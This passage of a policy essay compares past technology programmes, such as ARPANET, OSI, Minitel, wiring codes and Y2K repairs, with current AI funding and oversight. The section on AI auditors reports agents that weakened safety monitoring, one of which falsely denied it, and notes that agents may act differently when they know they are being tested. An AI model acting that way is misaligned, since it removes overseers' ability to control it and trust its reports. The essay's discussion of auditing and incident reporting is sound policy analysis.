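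DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, gave large contracts to a few universities and let its programme managers choose the projects. The National Science Foundation spread smaller grants among many universities, after other researchers had reviewed the proposals. A researcher whom one agency turned down could apply to another.

Ted Codd of IBM invented the relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but IBM was slow to sell it because it threatened an existing product. In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong wanted to build a relational database at the University of California, Berkeley. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research declined to fund the project because the military was already paying for other database research, but the National Science Foundation and two other military offices agreed. The Berkeley group gave away its source code,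 several start-ups sold databases based on the idea, and IBM eventually sold its own.

Having several funders also saved the Whirlwind computer. In the 1940s the Navy paid for it as part of a flight simulator, but the simulator ran far over budget and was never completed. When the Navy lost interest, the Air Force took it over for SAGE, a system to warn of Soviet bombers. By the time SAGE entered service, missiles were the greater threat. But its engineers had developed fast, reliable memory and computers that could respond to events as they happened, and the computer industry soon adopted both. The National Research Council judges that the two projects repaid their cost many times over, though it gives no calculation.

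Survivorship bias probably makes public research look more successful than it was, because the National Research Council drew its lessons mainly from fields that had produced something valuable. The Council acknowledges that history cannot show what would have happened without federal money. Companies developed the personal computer mostly on their own, and IBM researchers, not academics, first thought of the relational database. The database is still fairly persuasive evidence for public research, because IBM had a reason to hold the idea back.

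### ARPANET and NSFNET

DARPA, then called ARPA, started its computer network to save money. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office from 1966, worried that contractors were each buying the same expensive machines, and proposed linking the machines so that contractors could share them. The network used packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces that travel separately and rejoin at the other end. Taylor recalled that engineers at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, said flatly that it wouldn't work. IBM did not bid for the contract to build the network, which went to a small Massachusetts firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

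The first ARPANET site opened in Los Angeles in September 1969, and there were nearly 100 by 1975. People used the network for email, which one of the contractor's engineers added in 1972, but few used it to share computers.

ARPA also had experimental radio and satellite networks, and in 1973 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn began designing rules to connect all its networks. These rules became TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. Groups at Stanford, University College London and Bolt, Beranek and Newman turned them into working software. On January 1, 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old rules on its network, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP.

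NSF then funded NSFNET, a national network for universities that began by linking NSF's supercomputer centres. It paid for the central lines, or backbone, and gave regional networks start-up money on the understanding that they would later support themselves. Merit Network, a group of Michigan universities, ran the backbone from 1987 with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Merit's final report, *NSFNET*, explains that IBM wanted experience with TCP/IP, while MCI wanted a reputation for carrying data as well as calls. Both companies contributed more than their agreements required. The number of connected networks rose from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995.

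By then the main problem was who could use the backbone. NSF funding required that traffic serve research and education, but some regional networks had grown into businesses with paying customers. According to Fast Company Middle East, the organisation that Merit, IBM and MCI had set up to run the backbone also opened a commercial subsidiary. It was therefore competing with private providers that depended on the public network it ran.

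NSF resolved the conflict by shutting down its backbone in April 1995 and helping pay for four exchange points where private networks could pass traffic to one another (NSF 1996). A review in Reason of Shane Greenstein's *How the Internet Became Commercial* stresses that this replaced a single government contractor with several competitors. The handover would have been much riskier in 1988, when there were hardly any private providers to take over. Public research had also produced the web, which was the reason most people wanted a connection. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau created it at CERN, a European physics laboratory, and an NSF-funded centre produced Mosaic, the browser that made it popular.

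### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a programme to build a new generation of computers for artificial intelligence. The ministry hoped to overtake IBM and to answer the criticism that Japan only copied American technology. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the programme received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992. That was about $42 million a year, less than a quarter of what the American government had spent on computer science research in 1976.

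The ministry's research centre, ICOT, based its work on logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer lists the steps for the computer to follow. In a logic program, the programmer supplies facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and the computer works out the answers. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) calls this approach the project's "central working hypothesis". ICOT planned to make logic programs run fast by designing special machines with many processors working at once.

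The plan's two halves, logic programming and parallel computers, were hard to combine. Prolog, the best-known logic language, goes back and tries another rule whenever it reaches a dead end, which is hard to coordinate across many processors. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how ICOT switched to a kind of language that takes the first rule whose conditions hold and abandons the alternatives. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

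ICOT built what it had promised, including five parallel machines, an operating system and programs for tasks such as legal reasoning and proving theorems. Foreign experts reviewed the work in June 1992. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) concluded that the project had met its technical goals. He found that its programs showed the approach was practical, but didn't show that it was better than the alternatives. He thought ICOT should have let people who needed such programs develop them. Shapiro had designed a similar language himself, so he was unlikely to be biased against the project.

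The case for the hardware was the weakest. The five machines differed in design but all ran the same logic language, as the last row of the table above shows. "Did you really need to build five?" asked Clark (1992) in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. Another reviewer, in *Evaluation Report*, wondered whether general-purpose parallel machines would have done as well. Japanese companies refused to turn the machines into products, according to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a special machine soon lost its advantage. Some of the improvement came from a simpler style of processor that IBM had invented but hardly used before DARPA paid Berkeley and Stanford to develop it.

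Defenders reply that this is the wrong test. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was basic research to benefit the international community and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. On that view it succeeded, because other researchers used its results and some of the work continued after the funding ended. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, adds that the launch pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously.

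This defence is only partly right. ICOT published its results and gave away its software, as a basic research project should. But the plan that Shapiro quoted set a practical goal, hardware and software "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade", and the project missed it. Training doesn't justify the cost either. ICOT employed about 100 young engineers, so the project cost more than $4 million for each of them, although several hundred company staff also gained experience. The project was reasonable value as research, but people would probably have learned nearly as much from a smaller version with less special hardware.

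### OSI against TCP/IP

Committees and governments spent much of the 1980s preparing network standards that the internet does not use. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, traces the split to 1975. An international group under Cerf had agreed on a design in which each packet takes its own route. Telephone companies preferred to set up a fixed path first, as they did for a call, and the standards body they dominated rejected the proposal. Cerf went to work for ARPA, where he had to persuade only a small community of contractors.

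Others from the group started again in 1977 through the International Organization for Standardization. Their project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), aimed to let any computers communicate and to reduce the control of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully steered the discussions. Each standard had to pass through four stages of approval. When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use packets or fixed paths, they put both into the standard.

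That compromise had the drawbacks of both variety and choosing one design. Two products could follow OSI and still be unable to communicate because they implemented different options. Governments then had to write further specifications for which options to use.

OSI nevertheless looked certain to win. European governments supported it, as did large companies such as General Motors, which had dozens of plants with incompatible equipment. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI. Starting August 15, 1990, the Commerce Department required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought network products, according to NIST, the federal standards institute.

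The GOSIP rule was weaker than it sounded. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) points out that it covered what agencies bought, not what they used. Agencies could buy TCP/IP as well as OSI, add devices compatible with an existing network, or get a waiver from the head of the agency if OSI would harm their work. NIST could not enforce the rule. OSI also lacked finished standards for several things a large network needs, such as routing traffic and managing equipment.

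Many network administrators carried on with TCP/IP, according to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022). It was familiar and available, and ARPA had paid Berkeley to build it into a version of the Unix operating system that universities already used. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards. According to *History of Computer Communications*, even the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry group that promoted OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network in 1987 because its Sun computers did not yet support OSI.

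The government dropped the requirement in May 1995. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) let agencies choose among open standards, including the internet's. In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015) says that governments outside the United States wasted billions of dollars on OSI and that most of the internet's commercial benefit went to American companies. Landweber, who helped build an early American network, gives no financial accounts to support the figure. The American rule probably cost little, since agencies could easily ignore it.

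The OSI work still trained many network engineers, and the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity follow a format from a related standard. TCP/IP had weaknesses too. Its designers allowed for about 4 billion addresses, too few for today's internet. In 1992 internet engineers angrily rejected a replacement that drew on OSI, and their own replacement carried only about 1 percent of traffic in 2013.

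TCP/IP's success over OSI was only partly a case of an open contest beating a government's choice. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a summary of a later book by Russell, which argues that OSI was in some ways the more open process, because TCP/IP's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. ARPA also imposed TCP/IP in 1983 much more firmly than the Commerce Department imposed OSI in 1990. But ARPA's contractors had been building and testing TCP/IP for years by 1983, while federal agencies in 1990 had to specify a system that was still incomplete.

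### Minitel

France chose differently and had a working national network long before the web. In the 1970s it funded Cyclades, a research network whose packet design Cerf and Kahn drew on for TCP/IP. The telephone authority disliked that design, and Russell reports that the government withdrew the money between 1975 and 1978. The authority built its own network, which sent data along fixed paths, and from the early 1980s it offered telephone subscribers a small free terminal called Minitel.

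People could use Minitel to look up telephone numbers, book trains, check bank accounts and chat with strangers. Private companies ran most of the services. The French telephone authority charged users by the minute on their phone bills and passed much of the money on to the companies, which made it easy for small firms to get paid. By the early 1990s Minitel had more than six million terminals and over 20,000 services. It had overcome the problem that people had little reason to buy a terminal until there were services, which companies had little reason to offer until people had terminals.

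Minitel terminals had no storage and displayed only text and crude graphics. One authority controlled the network, so outsiders could not replace its underlying technology, whereas Berners-Lee could add the web to the internet. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel could hold back newer uses of information technology. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 14 percent of people in France used the internet in 2000, compared with 27 percent in Britain, 30 percent in Germany and 43 percent in the United States.

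Minitel may explain part of that gap, since people who could already book a train had less reason to buy a computer. It can't explain all of it, because Spain had the same low share without any network as popular as Minitel. The delay was short. By 2010, 77 percent of people in France were online, a higher share than in the United States. Minitel closed in 2012. France had useful online services more than a decade before most countries, but it also had a few years of slow internet adoption and an industry whose products hardly anyone abroad wanted.

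### American failures and successful choices

The United States funded several designs and still fell short of its goals. Partly in response to Japan, DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. It wanted a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system to help run naval battles, and it funded several rival parallel computers to make them possible. In their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that it advanced computing in many ways but came nowhere near the machine intelligence it had promised. Funding rival designs did not help much because every project depended on an ability that nobody yet knew how to create.

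Japan had already succeeded with a state-led project. In the late 1970s, MITI brought together five rival electronics companies to develop equipment and methods for making denser chips, with the companies paying more than half the cost. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) credits the project with helping Japan to dominate the market for memory chips. The goal was much safer than the Fifth Generation's because it was clear that customers would want chips with more memory. The companies that paid would also sell the results, and their engineers tried several ways of drawing the tiny circuits before settling on any.

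Europe's digital mobile phone standard, GSM, is an even clearer example of a common standard succeeding. Engineers compared eight experimental systems in Paris in 1986 and 1987 before agreeing on the main features, and European governments then reserved the same radio band for GSM. Service began in 1991, and by 2004 GSM had more than a billion subscribers worldwide. American regulators let each phone company choose its own digital system, so customers often could not use a phone from one network on another. But that freedom also let a young company, Qualcomm, show that a different radio technique worked. The next generation of phones used that technique everywhere, including in Europe.

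TCP/IP, the memory chip project and GSM suggest that a government can safely back one design once people have tested it and its future users have a stake in it. But three famous cases cannot show how often this works. OSI's future users also had a stake in it, and their conflicting interests helped slow it down.

### Public AI computing and "sovereign AI"

Governments now face the same choice with AI. Some pay for computing that researchers can share. Others pursue "sovereign AI", meaning models or data centres that their own country controls, so that it does not depend on a few American or Chinese companies.

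| Programme | What it does | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, National AI Research Resource pilot (2024) | Gives researchers time on many public and company systems | NSF's varied research grants |
| Japan, successor to the Fugaku supercomputer | Funds several studies, then builds one machine | Testing before choosing |
| South Korea, national AI models (2025) | Funds five teams and drops the weakest in stages | The GSM trials |
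| European Union, AI "gigafactories" (2025) | Helps pay for up to five very large computing sites | Several projects with a shared assumption |

The American pilot began in January 2024, with NSF, ten other federal agencies and 25 private partners contributing computing, data and software. Researchers propose their own projects, so the government does not have to guess which method will succeed. The pilot's resources are tiny compared with what the largest companies spend, so it is more useful for studying questions those companies neglect than for training models to compete with theirs.

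Japan has been more careful this time. EY Strategy and Consulting's *「次世代計算基盤に係る調査研究」3年間の振り返り* (2025) describes a three-year study for the next national supercomputer. The government received seven applications and chose four teams, under the research institute RIKEN, Kobe University, Keio University and the University of Tokyo. The work also covered new kinds of computing and how to run the system, so not all four teams were designing rival machines. RIKEN began development in January 2025 and named Fujitsu and Nvidia as partners that August. Unlike ICOT's machines, the new computer will share much of its technology with commercial products, so its software should still be useful if the machine disappoints.

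In August 2025, South Korea's government picked five teams, including groups from LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build large language models. It gave them computing power, data and money for staff, and planned to review them about every six months until two remained. This plan supports several competing teams while testing is cheap, then concentrates the money on the last two. But all five are building the same kind of model, so they could all fall behind foreign models for the same reason.

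The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, with a planned €20 billion fund and about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. Different groups would run the sites, but all would depend on strong European demand for large-scale computing, and probably on the same few chip suppliers. If that demand is slow to appear, five sites would lose more money than one would. The Commission could limit this risk by opening the sites in stages, as customers sign up.

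Buying rules may matter more than any of these budgets. If a ministry required its offices to use a national AI model before that model worked as well as the alternatives, it would repeat the OSI rule of 1990, and its staff would probably find similar ways around the requirement. It could instead set requirements that any supplier can meet, such as keeping data in the country and letting customers move to another model, and let the national model compete.

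## Safety codes, year-2000 repairs and computer security

Safety rules prevent fires and breakdowns, so their benefits are harder to see than those of a network standard, which people notice every time they send a message. This makes the benefits easy to overlook and just as easy to exaggerate. If a town installs better wiring and has no fires, the wiring may have prevented them, or there may have been little danger to begin with. American fire insurers had a strong reason to find out, because they paid for the damage.

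### How fire insurers made wiring safer

Insurers distrusted electricity from the start. In January 1882, eight months before Pearl Street opened, the Edison Electric Light Co complained in a bulletin that fires from arc lights, an older and brighter kind of lamp, had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people". New York's association of fire insurers had already adopted rules for wiring. Advice from the companies selling electricity was hard to trust. In 1889, after overhead wires had killed several people in New York, Edison wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current, which his rivals sold.

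The insurers found a more neutral expert through the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Builders had run miles of new wiring behind walls of plaster and jute, and in 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the site, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016). The fair's director strengthened the fire service and inspections in response. The insurers brought in William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, and agreed to cover the fair partly because of what he found. In 1894 Merrill opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, with backing from insurers and some equipment makers.

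By then the country had more than five competing sets of electrical safety rules, according to PASS National. Engineers, architects, street railways and insurers sent delegates to a joint conference in 1896. Electrical Contractor reports that 1,200 people in the United States and Europe received a draft for comment. The delegates unanimously recommended the resulting code, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. It had no legal force of its own, but many cities later wrote it into their laws.

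Insurance gave owners a reason to follow the wiring code. Suppose a factory is worth $100,000 and cheap wiring gives it a 1 percent chance of burning down each year. Wiring that meets the code costs $1,500 more and halves that chance, which reduces fire losses by an average of $500 a year. A fully insured owner who pays the same premium either way gains nothing from the better wiring. If the insurer takes $300 a year off the premium for following the code, the owner recovers the $1,500 in five years and the insurer keeps $200 a year, minus the cost of inspection.

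The discount works only if the insurer can check the wiring cheaply. An inspector could see where an electrician had run the wires but could not take every switch apart. Merrill's laboratory therefore tested switches, sockets and other parts before they went on sale. From 1906 it let manufacturers put labels on products that had passed, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches were as good as the sample it had tested. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, had advised owners to write the code and a list of approved fittings into every contract for electrical work.

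Manufacturers later began paying for the tests, which could have made the laboratory lenient. But they paid whether a product passed or failed, and only about half passed. Panels of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the engineers' findings.

The system protected people only from hazards that the testers knew about and somebody would pay to prevent. The laboratory's first report, in 1894, found a brand of asbestos paper fireproof but useless as electrical insulation. Fire experts, including the laboratory's, later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before people understood that breathing it could kill. The laboratory's newsletter also reported the deaths of workers who had touched live wires, but fire insurers had little direct reason to prevent electric shocks because those deaths cost them nothing.

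Nobody seems to have measured how many fires or deaths the code prevented. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the Chicago fair had no major electrical fire, but the fair lasted only six months and had other precautions too. The laboratory issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923, which shows that manufacturers valued the label but not that it saved lives. UL (2019) reports that in 1922 members of the insurers' national board were dismayed by the country's fire losses despite their work on prevention.

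Those losses don't show that the code failed, because fires had many other causes and far more buildings had electricity. If the number of wired buildings triples while the risk in each one halves, electrical fires still rise by 50 percent. A better test would compare electrical fires per wired building in cities that enforced the code early with those in cities that enforced it late. The best evidence available is that insurers, who saw the claims, helped fund the testing for about twenty years, contributing roughly a quarter of a million dollars by Merrill's account.

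### The year-2000 fault

In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that programmers recorded years with two digits, and many kept doing so after storage became cheap. Their programs would read 00 as 1900. In January 2000, payroll software at a Berlin opera house calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old and stopped the parents' family subsidy. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes this case and two main ways to repair the fault. Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but expensive, or make the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and the rest as 1920 to 1999, which was cheaper but would fail again in 2020.

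The United States spent about $100 billion on the year-2000 problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion.

Engineers showed that some of the danger was real by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, its reactor shut down. Chrysler tried it at a car factory in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

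After the repairs, most of the failures in January 2000 were small. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A botched repair stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The worst reported harm was in Britain, where software in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk did not get further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

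Sources disagree even on basic facts, such as what happened at nuclear plants. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactors that shut down. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reported that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations. In its summary, the Senate committee mentioned problems at only one plant and said they did not affect safety.

### Whether countries that spent little did as well

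Italy's official year-2000 body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious failures. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concludes from cases like this that most of the money spent specifically on year-2000 repairs was wasted, but the Senate committee judged the American spending necessary. Quiggin and Thomas, who defends the repairs, were both assessing their own earlier advice. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had predicted in 1999 that little would go wrong, and Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international year-2000 work.

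Goodwin found that the £1.6 million critics often cited as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its co-ordination office. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) made a better comparison, using estimates from the research firm IDC. It divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, because nobody knew how many computers each country had. The last row below instead uses IDC's estimate of $134 billion for all American spending.

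| | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1999 | $34 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Telephone lines in 1997 | 172 million | 26 million |
| Spending per line in 1999 | about $195 | about $97 |
| Spending per line in all years | about $780 | at least $97 |

Americans spent twice as much per line as Italians in 1999. Over all years, they spent twice as much if Italians had spread their spending over time in the same way, and about eight times as much if Italians had spent nothing before 1999. Italy therefore spent less than the United States, but its spending was not negligible.

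Spending is also a poor measure of how much repair people did. Fixing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automatic tools later cut that to a few cents. At 5 cents a line, a company that started late could fix at least 20 times as much software for the same money. Late starters also knew where to look. Experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to about 0.001 percent. Like Britain when it electrified, countries that started late gained by letting others go first, but if everyone had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or done the tests.

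Quiggin has stronger evidence from small businesses, many of which did little to prepare and had few reported problems. Many of them probably benefited from repairs that software companies had already made. But surveys before 2000 found that more than 70 percent of companies had encountered year-2000 errors, and the public had heard of almost none of these errors. The fault was therefore common, and usually cheap to fix once it appeared.

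Whether to repair a system in advance depends on what it does. Let *R* be the cost of finding and repairing the fault beforehand, *p* the chance that it would cause a failure, *F* the cost of repairing it afterwards, and *D* the damage done in the meantime. Repairing early costs less on average if

*R* < *p*(*F* + *D*).

Suppose checking a shop's computers costs $5,000, and there is a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost $2,000 to fix and $3,000 in lost sales. Waiting costs $500 on average, so the shop should wait. A hospital laboratory that could pay $50,000 to avoid a 10 percent chance of $5 million in harm should do so, even if the repairs later prove unnecessary. The British test results complicate this, because people can only fix a failure they have noticed, and *D* keeps growing until they do.

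Quiggin accepts that some crucial systems needed early repair, and hardly anyone now defends checking microwave ovens. The dispute is about the many office systems in between. A fair test would have been to list similar organisations in 1997, choose some at random for early repairs, and add up the costs of repairs and failures in both groups. Researchers could also have kept unrepaired copies of many programs and run them with the clocks set forward, although testing programs separately would not show how failures spread between connected systems.

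Governments did neither on any scale. Computerworld reported that IDC estimated organisations had overspent by $70 billion, or 22 percent of IDC's worldwide spending total of $320 billion. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending, which applies to many other kinds of protection, is that managers had good reason to spend their employers' money even when they doubted the danger. If they checked everything and nothing went wrong, they could always credit the checks. Waiting would save the company some money, but they risked being blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure.

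### Security added after the internet had spread

People did too little about internet security, and did it too late. The early network linked universities and research contractors who mostly trusted one another. Email programs did not check the sender's address, and passwords crossed the network unencrypted. Some computers let in users from a list of trusted machines without asking for a password. In a 1988 paper, David Clark, one of the internet's main designers, ranked the original design goals, and protection against hostile users was not among them.

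On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers. It got in by exploiting flaws in common software, guessing passwords and using lists of trusted machines. Morris apparently did not intend any damage, but the program kept infecting computers that already had a copy until they had no capacity left for other work. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this was little more than a guess. The audit office of the US Congress cited damage estimates from $100,000 to $10 million.

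Within weeks, DARPA funded the first emergency response centre, at Carnegie Mellon University. When people reported attacks, the centre's staff found people who could write repairs, then warned everybody else. The centre recorded 6 incidents in 1988, 252 in 1990 and 21,756 in 2000, partly because the internet was growing fast.

The basic design was much harder to change than a single faulty program. Many protections work only when both ends of a connection use them. If computers connect to one another at random, a protection installed on 10 percent of them covers only 1 percent of connections, and one installed on 50 percent covers only a quarter. Early adopters therefore get little benefit. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in the mid-1990s, but Firefox users did not load half of their pages over encrypted connections until about 2017.

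The designers were not necessarily wrong to leave out strong security in the 1970s. Encryption was slow on the computers of the time, and the American government restricted it. TCP/IP spread largely because it was free and already worked, and a more complicated version might have lost to a simpler rival. But a response centre would have been cheap to set up before the Morris worm, and administrators could have stopped trusting other machines by default without redesigning anything.

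### Auditors, insurers and incident reports for AI

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

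The companies already have failures to study. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. On October 20, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

Electrical codes worked under three conditions that AI meets only in part.

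| Condition | Wiring around 1900 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A known hazard | Fires and shocks that testers could reproduce | Some known kinds of misbehaviour, often hard to reproduce |
| An independent tester | A laboratory with common standards and a label it could refuse | Auditors the companies hire, alongside each company's internal standards |
| An insurer with money at stake | Fire insurers covered a large share of buildings | Little specialised cover, and some insurers want to exclude AI |

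A switch that passes a test will probably work the same way next week, but an AI agent may behave differently when it gets a new task or recognises that someone is testing it. Its developer may also replace the model within months. Merrill's inspectors kept returning to factories for a similar reason, but AI auditors would need to return far more often. Cases like the false denial also make it risky to rely on fixing failures afterwards, because the operator may not find out about them.

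Who pays auditors matters less than whether they can withhold something companies need. Manufacturers paid Merrill's laboratory, but it had influence because it could refuse a label that insurers and customers wanted. Before the year 2000, auditors could withhold approval of a company's accounts. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they might do so unless crucial systems were ready, and directors who had ignored their programmers began to act. The White House's published deadlines do not give AI auditors anything comparable to withhold.

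Insurance is the weakest of the three. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A refusal to insure can be useful, as it was before the Chicago fair, but only when the customer needs insurance. Following Merrill's example, a few start-ups now sell insurance for AI agents that pass their tests, but they have few past claims to base their prices on.

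Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1 percent chance of a costly AI failure in a year, and the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year. If the companies all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer gets no claims in most years and 10,000 in about one year in a hundred. Few insurers could survive that year, and none could pay for the catastrophes that some researchers fear.

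Better incident reporting would help auditors decide what to test and insurers decide what to charge, but companies have little reason to publish their failures. During the year-2000 changeover, 32 countries reported no incidents to the international co-ordination centre, although reliable news services reported many there. In 1998 Congress encouraged companies to share what they knew by limiting their liability for good-faith statements about the year-2000 problem. A similar law could protect AI companies that report incidents promptly, while still requiring them to compensate the people they harm.

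## Help for workers whose jobs disappeared

Companies that replace workers with machines rarely owe them compensation, though they may owe it to people harmed by their products. Economists call the loss of a job or its tasks to a machine "displacement". Some employers have retrained displaced workers, and governments have offered training, cash benefits or both. American workers could expect little help in the 1920s, so the telephone operators of that decade show how displacement affected people who mostly had to manage alone.

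### Telephone operators

In 1920 most Americans needed an operator to connect their telephone calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job, mostly for AT&T, the dominant telephone company. Turnover was so high that roughly one in seven of those born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted more than half of its network to dial telephones, which let callers connect themselves.

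Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. These cities usually switched all at once, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, got it in 1939. After a switch, the number of young telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

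The operators were hard to trace because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross found more than 27,000 of them in the next census, ten years later, by using online family trees that relatives had already linked to official records. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that had switched and cities that had not.

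| Age as an operator | Effect on still being an operator ten years later | Effect on having any job | Effect on the usual pay of her occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 points | −4 points | −6% |
| 21–25 | −7 points | −3 points (could be chance) | −6% |
| 26 and over | −14 points | −7 points | −4% |

The last column compares occupations by what women in them typically earned in 1940, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages. Displaced operators ended up in worse-paid kinds of work than operators in cities that had not switched, but the column does not show whether their own pay fell. Women over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of the job and the most likely to stop working when it disappeared.

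A government survey from 1933 gives some idea of how displaced telephone operators fared in the first year. Of 78 operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the operators.

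Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of 16- to 25-year-olds with a job hardly changed, even though the lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 percent of the age group. The estimate is too imprecise to fully rule out a loss of that size, but growth in other occupations supports the finding. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and in restaurant work by 0.8. Teenagers mostly went into restaurant work, so the usual pay in their occupations was about 2 percent lower.

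Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suggest that employers such as doctors and lawyers had wanted stenographers but could not easily hire them while AT&T was taking on so many young women. Wages in these jobs did not clearly fall, although a change of up to 10 percent could have gone undetected. Lower prices and faster calls can't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies often raised their prices after switching to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

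This adjustment depended on other employers wanting to hire. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a switch.

### German firms that retrained their own staff

AT&T could not offer most operators anything similar, but some employers can move people into other work. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2022) matched surveys of West German firms between 1992 and 2010 to their employees' full work histories. It counted how often firms reorganised, for example by merging departments or introducing teamwork. Such changes often accompany new technology, though a firm can also reorganise without buying any.

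Reorganisation reduced the share of routine jobs, which consist mainly of predictable, repeated tasks. But the people who had held them were no more likely than others to be out of work three years later, and their earnings had not suffered. More of them had moved up to abstract jobs, which involve analysis, planning or management, and about three-quarters of these extra moves were within the same firm. Firms that reorganised also provided more training. Over six years, outcomes were slightly worse, with some workers moving down into manual jobs.

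Most workers over 55 did not benefit. They became more likely to leave work, usually for good, even if they had a university degree or already did abstract work. Battisti and colleagues suggest that these workers had too few working years left for them or their firms to recover the cost of retraining. Training also increased less for employees without a vocational qualification or degree.

The employer's experience with training apprentices also mattered. In the quarter of firms that had no apprentices, reorganisation led to no extra moves into abstract jobs. Where apprentices made up 11 percent of the staff, each reorganisation raised a routine worker's chance of such a move by about half a percentage point over three years. That effect is modest, but a firm could reorganise several times in that period. Firms that train teenagers already have qualified trainers, which probably makes it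 easier to retrain adults.

Firms chose when to reorganise, so they may have done it when business was good and promotions were likely anyway. Battisti and colleagues checked this and found that, before reorganising, these firms promoted workers at a similar rate to firms that never reorganised. Even so, firms have little reason to retrain workers they plan to dismiss, or to teach skills that would help workers get a job with a competitor, so there is a case for public programmes.

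### General retraining and Trade Adjustment Assistance

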